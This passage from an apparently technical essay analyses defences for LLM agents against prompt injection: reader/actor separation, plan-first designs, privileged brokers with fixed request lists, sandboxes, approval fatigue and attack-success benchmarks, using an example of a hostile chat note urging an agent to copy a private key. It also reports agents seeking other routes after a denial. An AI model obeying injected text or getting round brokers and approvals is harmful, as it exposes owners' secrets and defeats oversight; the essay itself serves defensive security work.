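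The actor handled the email without reading any of it. An instruction hidden in the email could corrupt the summary, but it could not make the actor call a tool, because it never entered the actor's context. In the dual-LLM pattern, the controller keeps dangerous text from the privileged side, much as OpenSSH's monitor keeps the secret key from the unprivileged side by returning only a signature.

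Willison allows the controller to pass the reader's output to the actor only if the reader's job is to sort text into fixed categories and the controller has checked that the answer is exactly one of them. Free text from the reader must never reach the actor, even after several rounds of processing. The summarising agent that OpenClaw recommends does not meet this condition.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the actor undoes the protection. It also fails if an attacker persuades the owner to paste hostile text into a request, because the actor treats the owner's words as trusted.

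According to Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, researchers at Google DeepMind found a further weakness two years later. In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in some meeting notes. The actor correctly plans to look up the address, fetch the document and send it. But the reader extracts the address from the notes, and an injected instruction can make it return the attacker's address instead. The actor passes on a reference to that address without seeing the address itself, so the document goes to the attacker.

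This is Hardy's confused deputy problem: the owner authorised an email to Bob, but the attacker chose the destination. DeepMind's CaMeL system addresses it by recording which values came from untrusted sources and checking them before a tool uses them.

### The plan-first pattern

The plan-first pattern also keeps untrusted text from influencing the choice of actions, in this case by making the plan before reading any of that text. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, the agent first makes a plan P = π_plan(T, ∅, ∅), using only trusted text. A second component then carries out the plan and may read the untrusted text U, but the runtime permits only the actions that P authorises.

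Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, illustrate this with a request to send the day's schedule to the user's boss. The plan has two steps: read the calendar, then email the boss. A hostile calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the recipient, which the plan has already fixed, but it can still change the body of the email. The researchers compare the pattern to control-flow integrity, which stops an attacker from changing the order in which a program executes its instructions.

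For the volunteer group, the plan would be to read the chat, write a summary, restart the web service and post the summary. The note arrives too late to add a step that copies the key. This works because the owner's request already determined every action.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a version in which the model writes a short program instead of a plan. The program can call tools and pass untrusted text to a model that has no tools. The code is fixed before the agent reads anything from outside, but the untrusted values it handles can still be wrong.

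### Where the analogy with OpenSSH fails

OpenSSH's designers knew in advance which privileged operations a login needs, because the SSH protocol specifies them. They could list the operations, put them in order and refuse everything else. An agent's owner may make a request that requires actions nobody can list beforehand. If the owner tells the agent to fix whatever the members are complaining about, the agent has to read the complaints to find out what to do, which could be restarting the web service, freeing disk space or renewing a security certificate.

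A strictly separated actor's choice does not depend on U, so it cannot do this job unless it can find the fault another way. A plan made before reading the chat would have to include every possible repair or be as broad as "do what the messages require", which authorises too much. Hu and colleagues see the same difficulty in software engineering, where an agent inspects files, runs commands, sees them fail and revises its diagnosis.

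The policy also changes from one task to the next. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to post a comment on a GitLab issue. It needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions. A person or a program has to work out the new policy from the user's plain-language request, when the context may already contain an outsider's text. Clearing the context first would be safer, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

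OpenSSH's monitor can also check facts that an agent's broker often cannot. For example, the monitor can compare a password with its own records. If a reader reports that members need the web service restarted, the broker can check that the request is well formed and that policy permits restarts, but it usually has no independent record of whether members complained or whether the complaint was honest.

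The actor is a weaker counterpart to the monitor than the broker is, because the actor is a model. A system's trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure, and security engineers try to keep it small and predictable. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can build provable defences on a base whose behaviour is probabilistic. A designer can read 900 lines of monitor code and work out how it will handle every request, but nobody can work out how a large model will respond to every possible paragraph.

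The case for separation is in one respect stronger for agents than for OpenSSH. OpenSSH's child process becomes dangerous only if an attacker finds a programming error, and the developers can fix each error they learn of. An agent's message reader can follow a hostile instruction without any such error. OpenSSH also relaxes its restrictions once a user logs in, but the stranger who wrote an email never logs in, so the message reader should stay under restrictions like those OpenSSH applies before login.

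### Limiting the information that crosses

A hostile message can influence the next action whenever an honest one can. If the reader can select any of n actions for the actor or broker to carry out, an attacker who controls the reader can select any of them too. Security and utility therefore conflict, because no design can keep the reader's full range of choice and deny it to an attacker unless something other than the message shows which choice is right.

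One option is to stop untrusted text from influencing the agent's actions at all, which suits tasks whose steps the owner can fix in advance. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They think a general-purpose agent is unlikely to meet this standard with current kinds of language model, and they recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

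A designer can also let a small amount of information pass from the component that reads to the one that acts. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches files for the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate reader examines each file and returns only true or false. An attacker could get a hostile file marked as an invoice, but could achieve the same by planting a real invoice. The hostile file cannot make the agent send other files or change the recipient.

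The attacker's influence is easy to measure by counting the possible messages. A true-or-false answer carries one bit, and a choice from eight repairs carries three bits. The designer can check, for each of the eight, whether the owner could tolerate a stranger choosing it at any time. Sequences need more care, because ten choices from eight options allow 8^10 sequences, or about a billion. Limiting how often and in what order the broker performs operations reduces this number, much as OpenSSH's table of permitted requests does.

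Fixed lists make a system less useful, however, because untrusted text often mixes a few relevant facts with a lot of irrelevant material, and the designer may not know beforehand which facts will matter. Hu and colleagues argue that systems with fixed channels therefore lose utility or need new engineering for each kind of task.

Their alternative is a short free-text hint, H. The component that reads U also sees the privileged component's history, so it can leave out whatever the privileged component already knows and pass on only what the next action requires. They write the aim as choosing H to minimise

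D(π_s(T, H, I_t), π(T, U, I_t)), subject to Budget(H) ≤ b.

D measures how far apart two actions are. Its first term is the action the privileged component takes with the hint, and its second is the action an undivided agent would take after reading everything. The maximum length of the hint is b. The formula states a goal, which Hu and colleagues approximate by instructing the model to write brief, relevant hints.

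Their security argument is that a useful hint can be shorter than a successful attack. In their experience, injections that work on the strongest models tend to be long because they have to persuade the model gradually. If a hint needs fewer characters than an attack, a length limit between the two would let most useful hints through and block most attacks.

The argument is plausible, but it depends on how models behave and doesn't give the kind of bound that a fixed list gives. Hu and colleagues limit hints to 100 characters in some tests. If each character is one of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, a hint of that length can carry about 657 bits, far more than it takes to name a file and ask for its deletion. The limit protects the file only if the model doesn't act on such a short request, and a future attacker may find short wordings that work. Hu and colleagues add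 a detector that screens the hints, and they state that the design has no formal guarantee.

A broker can still limit the damage when a hint misleads the actor. If the broker allows only a restart or a disk clean-up on the volunteer group's server, it will refuse a misled actor's request to copy the private key.

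## How a privileged broker works

Suppose the owner of the volunteer group's agent takes away its shell tool and installs a broker on the server. The agent still reads and answers the chat. When a service needs restarting, the agent has to send a request to the broker, a short program with no language model in it. This version of the design has no actor. The reader fills in the request itself, so the broker has to treat every request as if a stranger had written it.

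### The components

The reader and the broker run under separate accounts, and the operating system keeps each out of the other's files. Neither account can read the server's private key, since restarting a service does not require it. Running them on separate machines would protect the broker even against a flaw in the operating system, but someone would have to maintain the second machine.

Since the model usually runs elsewhere, the reader on the server is only a small runtime with no shell tool, no passwords and almost no network access. *Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) describes OpenParallax, an open-source agent in which the process that talks to the model can reach only the model provider and a privileged process on the same machine. A reader normally needs a key for the provider, but a proxy can hold the key instead. In NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, a runtime for confining agents, a supervisor outside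 the agent's sandbox keeps the real credentials and inserts them into a request only after checking it.

A sandbox with one wrong setting can look like a working one, so OpenParallax tests its sandbox at every start. The process that talks to the model tries to write a file on the host, read a known file, connect to a forbidden address and inspect the privileged process. If any attempt succeeds, the agent does not start.

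The reader and the broker communicate over a local channel that other programs cannot use. On Linux this can be a Unix socket, which lets the broker look up the account at the other end through the operating system. OpenParallax gives the reader a random token and checks it on the first message. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) ties each permission to the identity of one process, so no other process can use a stolen token. These checks identify the program that sent a request, but not whose words caused it to send the request.

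Each request names an operation and a service. There are four operations, `status`, `start`, `stop` and `restart`, and ten services, including the website, the database and the backup program. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, define such a vocabulary formally as a finite action calculus, (A, T, P, σ). A is a finite set of action types, T the system of types for their parameters, P the set of policy conditions, and σ the function that makes the decision:

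σ: A × T × Context → {allow, deny}

On the group's server, A has four members and T permits one parameter with ten possible values. The function σ is ordinary code, here a table of permitted requests and a counter for recent restarts. The broker never reads the chat, so a persuasive message cannot change its decision.

If the policy permits the request, the broker clears the environment variables and starts the program that controls services, using a full path and a list of separate arguments. No shell interprets the line, so punctuation in it can't start a second command. The broker matches the name `web` against its list and passes its own stored name for the service as an argument, rather than the reader's text.

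Finally, the broker returns a short result and records the request, the decision and the outcome in a log that the reader's account cannot change. OpenParallax uses a hash chain, in which each entry depends on a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. An intruder who controlled the broker could recompute the whole chain, so it helps to keep a copy of the log on another machine.

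### Forty requests

Four operations and ten names give 40 possible requests, and anything else fails to parse. A hijacked reader can therefore use the broker only for those requests, and the owner can review them all in an evening and decide on each one.

There are too many possible sequences of requests to review one by one. But each service is either running or stopped, so any sequence, however many interruptions it causes, leaves the ten services in one of 2^10 = 1,024 states. The owner should look for states that help an attacker elsewhere. For example, if one of the services blocks repeated password guesses, stopping it does no damage by itself but helps someone who is guessing passwords.

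The policy can permit far fewer requests than the vocabulary can express. For example, the owner might let the broker run `status` for all ten services and `restart` for three of them without asking, which makes 13 automatic requests. Starting or stopping those three services would require the owner's approval, which makes six more, and the broker would refuse the other 21. Automatic requests could then leave a service stopped only if it failed to come back after a restart.

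### The group chat with a broker

As before, the owner asks for a summary of the chat and a restart of the web service, and the forty messages include the hijacked account's note about the private key. The next table shows how the broker handles several requests the reader might send.

| Request | Broker's check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `restart web` | On the automatic list, first restart this hour | The web service restarts |
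| `copy`, with the path of the private key | No such operation | Refusal |
| `restart`, with the path of the private key | Not one of the ten names | Refusal |
| `stop web` | Requires approval | The owner gets a prompt |
| `restart web`, for the fourth time in an hour | Over the limit of three | Refusal |

The restart works and the key stays where it is, even if the model follows the note completely.

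The note could ask for restarts instead. The broker cannot distinguish a restart the owner wanted from one the attacker wanted, because both arrive as `restart web`. If a restart takes the site down for ten seconds, the limit of three an hour keeps the outage to 30 seconds in that hour. But an attacker can use up the limit, and then the broker refuses the owner's request. The owner would have to log in to the server and restart the service by hand.

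The broker doesn't protect the summary. A hijacked reader could leave out another member's warning, invent a complaint or report a restart that never happened. The owner could discover the invented restart by checking the log, but not the missing warning. The reader can also post to the group anything it has read, so the owner shouldn't let it read private conversations as well.

### Command output as untrusted text

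Suppose the owner adds an operation that returns the latest entries in the web server's log. These entries contain the addresses that visitors requested, and a visitor can put any text in an address. The entries may also contain secrets, such as a login token in a link. The operation would bring strangers' text into the model's context and give the reader secrets that it could post to the group.

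The strangers' text does little extra harm on this server, because the policy already assumes that an attacker controls the reader, and more hostile text doesn't add to the requests the reader can make. The same text would be far more dangerous in a design with an actor, because the actor's context has to stay free of outside text. The secrets are a problem in both designs.

The broker can avoid both problems by returning very little. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) presents a formal model in which a monitor allows or denies each request, and the agent stores only "ok" or "fail" as the result. The group's broker needs to return slightly more for `status`, which could be "running", "stopped" or "failed".

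With such short results, the agent cannot explain why a service failed. The broker could show the full error message to the owner on a page that no model reads. That works as long as the owner doesn't paste the message into the chat.

### Separation of duties and bound approvals

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) tests a broker that also handles approvals. Separation of duties is an old accounting rule that nobody should both propose and approve a sensitive transaction. In Jing's system, a planner drafts actions, a policy gate returns ALLOW, ASK or DENY, an executor runs the approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log. The program is 1,635 lines of Python with a file of 17 policy rules.

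The planner can send an ordinary shell command or a structured intent, which contains an operation from a fixed list, absolute paths and typed arguments. The gate can check a structured intent without parsing shell syntax.

An approval to run a script needs to cover the script's contents. Otherwise, after the owner approves a repair script that the reader wrote, a hijacked reader can change the file before it runs. Jing's first version had this flaw, and in two of seven end-to-end tests, a file altered after approval deleted a decoy. The gate now records a hash of the file when it evaluates the request, and both the gate and the executor recompute the hash before the file runs. Any change to the file invalidates the approval. The executor's check raised the share of attacks blocked in this category from 61.3% to 90.3% of 31 cases.

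Each approval also works only once. An earlier version that allowed reuse blocked only 77.8% of attempts to replay an old approval, and the corrected version blocked all of them.

Jing's benchmark has 313 cases:

- 54 legitimate tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations
- 122 dangerous operations in disguise, for instance with an unusual form of a file path
- 31 attacks on approvals
- 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file

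The cases begin with a finished action, so they test the broker as if an attacker already controlled the agent. Jing counted ASK as permission, in case the agent could approve its own requests. The table gives the main results for the 117 disguised operations that could run.

| Version | Disguised attacks permitted | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate for command strings | 43.6% | 0% |
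| Full architecture without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full architecture with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox accounts for the whole drop from 30.8% to 7.7% and for the refused tasks. For example, the gate permitted work in a temporary folder, but the sandbox allowed writing only in the session's working folder. Aligning the two sets of rules should recover some of these tasks.

The results are less informative about structured intents. A version that accepted only structured intents was tested on just 18 attacks and permitted 4 of them (22.2%, 95% confidence interval 9.0% to 45.2%). The final version still accepts shell commands, so the 7.7% figure does not measure a narrow broker like the one on the group's server.

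The figures for the final version also come from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran the attacks against the real sandbox, 5 of the 66 usable cases (7.6%) had an effect. This rate is close to the modelled one partly by luck, because these were not the cases the model had predicted. Three cases deleted files inside the workspace, and a fourth was unclear because the agent had created scratch files. In the fifth, a command escaped the sandbox and deleted a file on another disk volume.

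For comparison, Jing told three language models to require approval before any dangerous action and gave them 150 of the cases. Between 89.8% and 100% of the disguised attacks succeeded. These rates overstate the models' failures, because Jing counted a model that asked for approval, as instructed, as having permitted the action. The models' inconsistency is stronger evidence against them, since five repetitions of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

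The benchmark also uncovered four programming defects that design review had missed. One made two kinds of structured intent fail every time, which made the broker look strict. Another lost 9.66% of log entries when two programs wrote at once and 31.32% when eight did. A file lock stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

Jing, an independent researcher, wrote both the system and the benchmark and ran everything on one Windows machine. The results are good evidence that binding approvals to bytes stops a real attack, but the overall percentages might not carry over to other systems.

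### Approval fatigue

Binding an approval to exact bytes doesn't help if the owner approves without reading. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its programming agent Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic also had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

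Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing the prompts with an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were also working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Still, independent research supports the same conclusion. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group set rules in advance and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. A person had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group.

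Part of the problem is that an approval prompt may not show what the user is authorising. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A prompt from the group's broker would name the action, such as stopping the web service, which is easy to understand.

Clear prompts are probably not enough, though. Yan's prompts also described each action. The group with advance rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts, compared with 18 for the group that approved every action, but blocked less overreach, by 20.1 percentage points. The owner should therefore have the broker refuse intolerable actions outright and use approvals only where a careless "yes" would be only a nuisance.

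The broker also has to handle attempts to wear the owner down. OpenParallax limits the number of approval prompts and, by default, treats five minutes of silence as a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that agents look for another way after a denial. A reader with 40 requests has few alternatives to try compared with an agent that has a shell.

### Tasks that need arbitrary commands

Some jobs, such as finding out why the website's photo gallery broke, don't fit a fixed list of operations. Bhattarai and Vu argue that a finite action calculus isn't too restrictive, because the owner can add any legitimate operation to it. They exclude only unlimited free-form execution, but debugging often requires it.

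A disposable sandbox can let the message reader run any command at much lower risk than direct shell access. The broker could run each command in a fresh environment that has a copy of the website's code but no keys, passwords, member data or network access, then delete the environment afterwards. A hijacked reader would find no secrets there to steal, but it could waste processor time, so the broker has to set a limit.

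The repair still has to reach the real website. The sandbox could output the changed files for the owner to review, and the broker would then install only the exact bytes the owner approved. The review has to be careful, because a hijacked agent could hide a back door in the changes.

*Tether* (2026) describes a way to automate part of this review. The system runs a terminal command in a temporary layer over the file system, so changes don't affect the real files, and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. If the policy permits every action so far, Tether applies the changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them. Tether checks what the command did against the policy, so it doesn't have to predict the effects from the command's text.

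Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that automatically approving every command inside a sandbox works only if the sandbox is correctly configured. Jing's sandbox was misconfigured, with a gap for deletions on another disk volume.

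### Where existing systems put the boundary

OpenParallax puts the boundary between the model and the tools. One process runs the conversation with the model, and another, the engine, checks tool calls before executing them. The checks start with fixed rules, then use known patterns and a trained classifier, then a second language model, and finally a person's decision. Not every request goes through every stage.

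Fokou tested the engine by sending it 280 harmful tool calls directly, as if an attacker controlled the agent. The engine blocked 277 (98.9%) and refused none of 50 legitimate actions. A stricter setting blocked all 280 but also refused 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. These results somewhat overstate the engine's performance, since Fokou had added rules to close gaps found in earlier testing.

The engine accepts shell commands, so it has to recognise dangerous ones among unlimited possibilities. Fixed policy rules settled only 43 of the 280 cases. The engine checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents, so a hijacked agent could write a harmful script and then run it. The test results and this gap contradict the claim in OpenParallax's *Architecture Overview* that "even a fully compromised Agent cannot cause harm".

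OpenShell puts the boundary around the whole agent, including its shell. A message can still cause the agent to run a command, but the command runs in a sandbox where the operating system limits its access to files and the network. The supervisor checks outgoing requests, and for some kinds of traffic it can let the agent read from a service but not write to it. A separate tool, the policy prover, uses formal logic to check whether a policy grants more than the operator intended. On the group's server, the owner would keep the private key outside the sandbox and let the agent request restarts through a narrow web service, which would itself be a broker.

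*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's design for an agent that uses websites. The planning model reads web pages and proposes clicks, typing and navigation. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action serves the user's goal. It receives information about the action but not the unfiltered page, so text on a hostile page cannot reach it directly. Because the critic is also a model, a hijacked planner might still influence it through the details of a proposed action.

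Chrome's design also limits which websites the agent can read and which it can act on, with separate lists for each task. The first release used a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. Ordinary code restricts model-generated addresses to known public ones, since a made-up address could carry private data. The agent asks the user before opening certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites, and tries to ask before making a purchase.

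*Hardened Multi-Agent Architecture*, a guide for OpenClaw, divides the work between two main agents. One reads the chat and has no shell, browser or network access. It sends tasks as free text to a "computer" agent, which has a shell and a browser and runs in a container that can reach only approved hosts.

| System | Location of the boundary | What crosses it | What makes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
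| The group's broker | Between reader and broker | An operation and a service name | Fixed rules, sometimes the owner |
| OpenParallax | Between the model's process and the tools | Tool calls, including shell commands | Fixed rules, classifiers, a second model or a person |
| OpenShell | Around the whole agent | File access and network requests | Fixed rules |
| Chrome's agent | Between the planning model and the browser | Clicks, typing and navigation | A second model, fixed rules and the user |
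| Hardened OpenClaw | Between the chat agent and the computer agent | Free text | The computer agent's model, with filters on its tools |

### Delegation in free text

Free-text delegation largely reopens the path from message to command. In the group chat, a hijacked chat agent could tell the computer agent to restart the web service and copy the private key, and describe both as routine maintenance. The computer agent would have less reason for suspicion than the chat agent, because it would see the request without the surrounding chat. The guide tells the computer agent to treat such messages as potentially untrusted, but notes that this depends on the model complying. It calls the message tool the "dominant residual risk".

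The container still limits the damage. The server's key isn't inside it, so the computer agent could not copy the key. The agent also could not restart the web service, which runs outside the container. The guide offers two ways to run jobs on the host. The owner can add a separate unsandboxed agent that no chat service can reach, which keeps the note away from the host but requires a separate request for the restart. Or the owner can run the computer agent without a sandbox. The note's instructions could then expose the key if that agent's account can read it, although they would first have to get past two models and the guide's filters.

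Bhattarai and Vu's planner-worker design looks similar but adds a stronger check. The planner reads untrusted documents and can only propose actions. The worker carries out those actions and receives labelled summaries or extracted fields instead of the documents. A summary can still contain an instruction, as with OpenClaw's summarising agent, but every privileged action by the worker has to pass the function σ, which doesn't depend on either component's judgement. In their example, a document contains a hidden instruction to email a private key, and σ blocks the action because the key is labelled "confidential".

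Bhattarai and Vu report no tests of the design. Their targets include wrongly blocking less than 5% of legitimate actions and losing less than 10% of completed tasks. Jing's system refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks, which would miss the first target, though the test cases differ. The guarantee covers only actions that pass through σ with correct labels, and labels are hard to maintain once a model has rewritten the text.

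The owner of the hardened OpenClaw setup could use the check without adopting the whole design. If the chat agent could send only typed requests to a broker on the host, it could request `restart web` directly, and the restart would not need a second model.

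## Experiments on defences that leave the agent undivided

A broker takes work to build, and someone has to write its policy. The main alternative is to keep one agent with all its tools and make it better at resisting injected instructions. The volunteer group's agent would then keep its shell, and the owner would rely on the agent to read the note about the private key without acting on it.

### Training, marking and detection

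Developers can train a model to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt above the user's request and the request above text that tools return. They generate conversations where a lower source contradicts a higher one, and reward the model for following the higher one. The quality of the attacks in the training data limits how well this works. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play and uses to find weaknesses in its models before release.

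Training a model on more attacks does not always make it more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on attacks from two automated tools, one of which had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. They then tried three new attacks on 40 tasks where simple attacks had beaten the original model. At worst, the copy trained on the larger collection failed on 19 tasks and the other copy on 11. This is a small test, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four comparisons. The researchers think the tools kept rewording a few tricks, so the model never learned to resist others.

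The runtime can also mark untrusted text, as OpenClaw does with its boundary markers. Some methods alter the text, such as by inserting a special character between words. Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) mention one such technique, spotlighting, in *LivePI*. Like instruction ranking, it is meant to preserve information about where text came from. Marking adds little overhead, but it works only if the runtime can identify which text is untrusted.

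A detector is a classifier that scores how likely incoming text is to contain an injection. If the score exceeds a threshold, the runtime can remove the text, warn the agent or stop the run. Harmless text sometimes exceeds the threshold too. Suppose 10 of 10,000 emails contain injections, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 9 emails that contain injections and about 100 harmless ones.

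Removing a flagged email also removes any facts the agent needed from it. In research that Help Net Security describes, the detector PromptGuard blocked one attack slightly more often than the researchers' best training method did, but the agent using PromptGuard completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

### Current attack rates

The most recent independent figures come from the security company Gray Swan, which launched a public tracker of AI hazards in December 2026. Its injection test measures how often at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives rates of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with slightly higher rates for Anthropic's models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, 94.3%, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's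 Kimi K3.1 Pro. Open-weight models, which an OpenClaw owner could run locally, generally did worse.

Gray Swan (2026) states that it funds its public tests itself and controls the findings, though it also runs private evaluations for AI companies. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gray Swan keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data.

Developers publish their own results in system cards, the safety documents released with new models. In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, for several kinds of tool. The table shows the results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons before acting.

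| Test | Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Shade, Gray Swan's automated tool | 200 | 7.03% | 0.56% | 0.18% |
| Operating a computer's screen, 14 scenarios | Shade | 200 | 7.14% | 0.54% | 0.25% |
| Web browsing, 129 scenarios | Professional testers | 10 | 31.5% | 3.70% | 0% |

The extra safeguards in the first two tests were detectors that inspect tool results. The browsing test also used a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Even with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable, at 95% confidence.

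The coding test is the closest to a chat agent with a shell. At least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios without the detectors, and in 4 with them on. Shade had practised these scenarios on earlier models, so an attacker who practised on Opus 5 might do better.

Anthropic considers its tests harsher than real conditions, because real attackers don't know the target's set-up and could be detected if they try repeatedly. That argument is weaker for OpenClaw, because an attacker can practise on a private copy, although they still wouldn't know the owner's settings and files.

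Anthropic also reports results on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks from a Gray Swan competition, chosen because they worked on several models. Opus 5 failed 0.2% of the time when the attacker had one attempt and 2.0% of the time when the attacker had up to 15. The corresponding rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards.

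*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for a newer OpenAI model: 99.99% resistance to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. The indirect figure matters more for an agent that reads email, and it implies nearly three failures in every hundred attempts.

Attack success rates from different system cards are hard to compare. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a coding test in February 2026. Opus 4.8, a later model, failed 7.03% of the time in the July coding test. The most likely explanation is that the attacks had improved, which would mean that Opus 4.6's perfect result was partly due to weak attacks.

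### LivePI's tests of OpenClaw

Zhao and colleagues tested OpenClaw itself. They installed it on a rented server with working email and chat accounts, a browser and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They combined seven places where hostile text could arrive, 12 attack techniques and five goals, such as disabling the firewall or forwarding private emails. The feasible combinations gave 169 cases. An attack counted as successful if the injected text affected the agent and the agent achieved the attacker's goal. A language model judged the results, and the researchers checked for side effects such as sent emails and transfers.

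| Source of the hostile text | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| Local document | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Link to a code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
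| All | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

The group-chat attacks worked on every model, partly because of how OpenClaw labelled the messages. Zhao and colleagues found that it gave group members' messages the role "user" and tool results a separate role. A model trained to rank instructions by source would therefore rank a stranger's message as highly as the owner's. Fifteen of the 18 successful attacks on Opus 4.6 came through group chat. Without the group-chat attacks, the success rate would have been 1.9% on Opus 4.6 and still about 20% on GPT-5.3-Codex.

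In these attacks, a group member mentioned the agent and gave it an order. They were therefore direct injections in the sense used here, although Zhao and colleagues class them as indirect. An allowlist of senders would stop such orders unless they came from a hijacked account.

Zhao and colleagues then added two defences. One searches incoming text for known injection patterns. The other, much like a filter on shell commands, uses fixed rules to allow each tool call, block it or refer it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, no attack achieved its goal before one of these defences was triggered. Across 123 ordinary tasks, the rules referred 8 of 899 tool calls to a person and blocked one.

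The zero is less impressive than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues wrote the rules for these attacks, including seven for the particular resources at risk. Calls referred to a person also count as successful defences, though a careless owner might approve them. The result is partly due to ordinary code outside the model, which a broker also relies on.

### Attackers who adapt

Testing a model on a fixed set of attacks shows whether it resists those attacks, but a real attacker can change the text after each failure. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed published defences against prompt injection. OpenClaw's maintainers cite published success rates above 80% for adaptive attacks against the best defences.

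*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes the Gray Swan competition, in which people could revise their attacks. According to Gray Swan, 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, some with coding agents. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent also hid the harmful action from the user, so an attacker who didn't mind being noticed would probably have succeeded more often.

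Results from a fixed set of attacks can mislead because they don't measure how an agent handles attacks unlike those in the set. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic tested Claude Code's auto mode on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for this agent that succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of trials.

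Training against varied attacks seems to help. PIPETTE, a system described in a Help Net Security report, rewards an attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, ready-made attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. Attackers who revised their text about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 weak tasks.

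Most of these results come from testing models in test environments, whereas owners use complete products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan competition with large prizes for injections against agents in the form their developers release, which should give more realistic figures.

### Repeated attempts

Let p be the probability that one hostile message succeeds. If n messages succeed or fail independently, the probability of at least one success is

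P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each message independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the competition, the chance that at least one of 500 messages succeeds is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92%. The chance reaches 50% at 139 messages.

Treating attempts as independent is a simplification, because attempts against the same agent have a lot in common. Suppose an attack always works in one set-up out of 200 and never in the others. The average success rate is 0.5%, but sending the same message 500 times to one randomly chosen agent still has only a 0.5% chance of success. Real systems fall somewhere between this case and full independence. The next table compares the formula with published results, including figures for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

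| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
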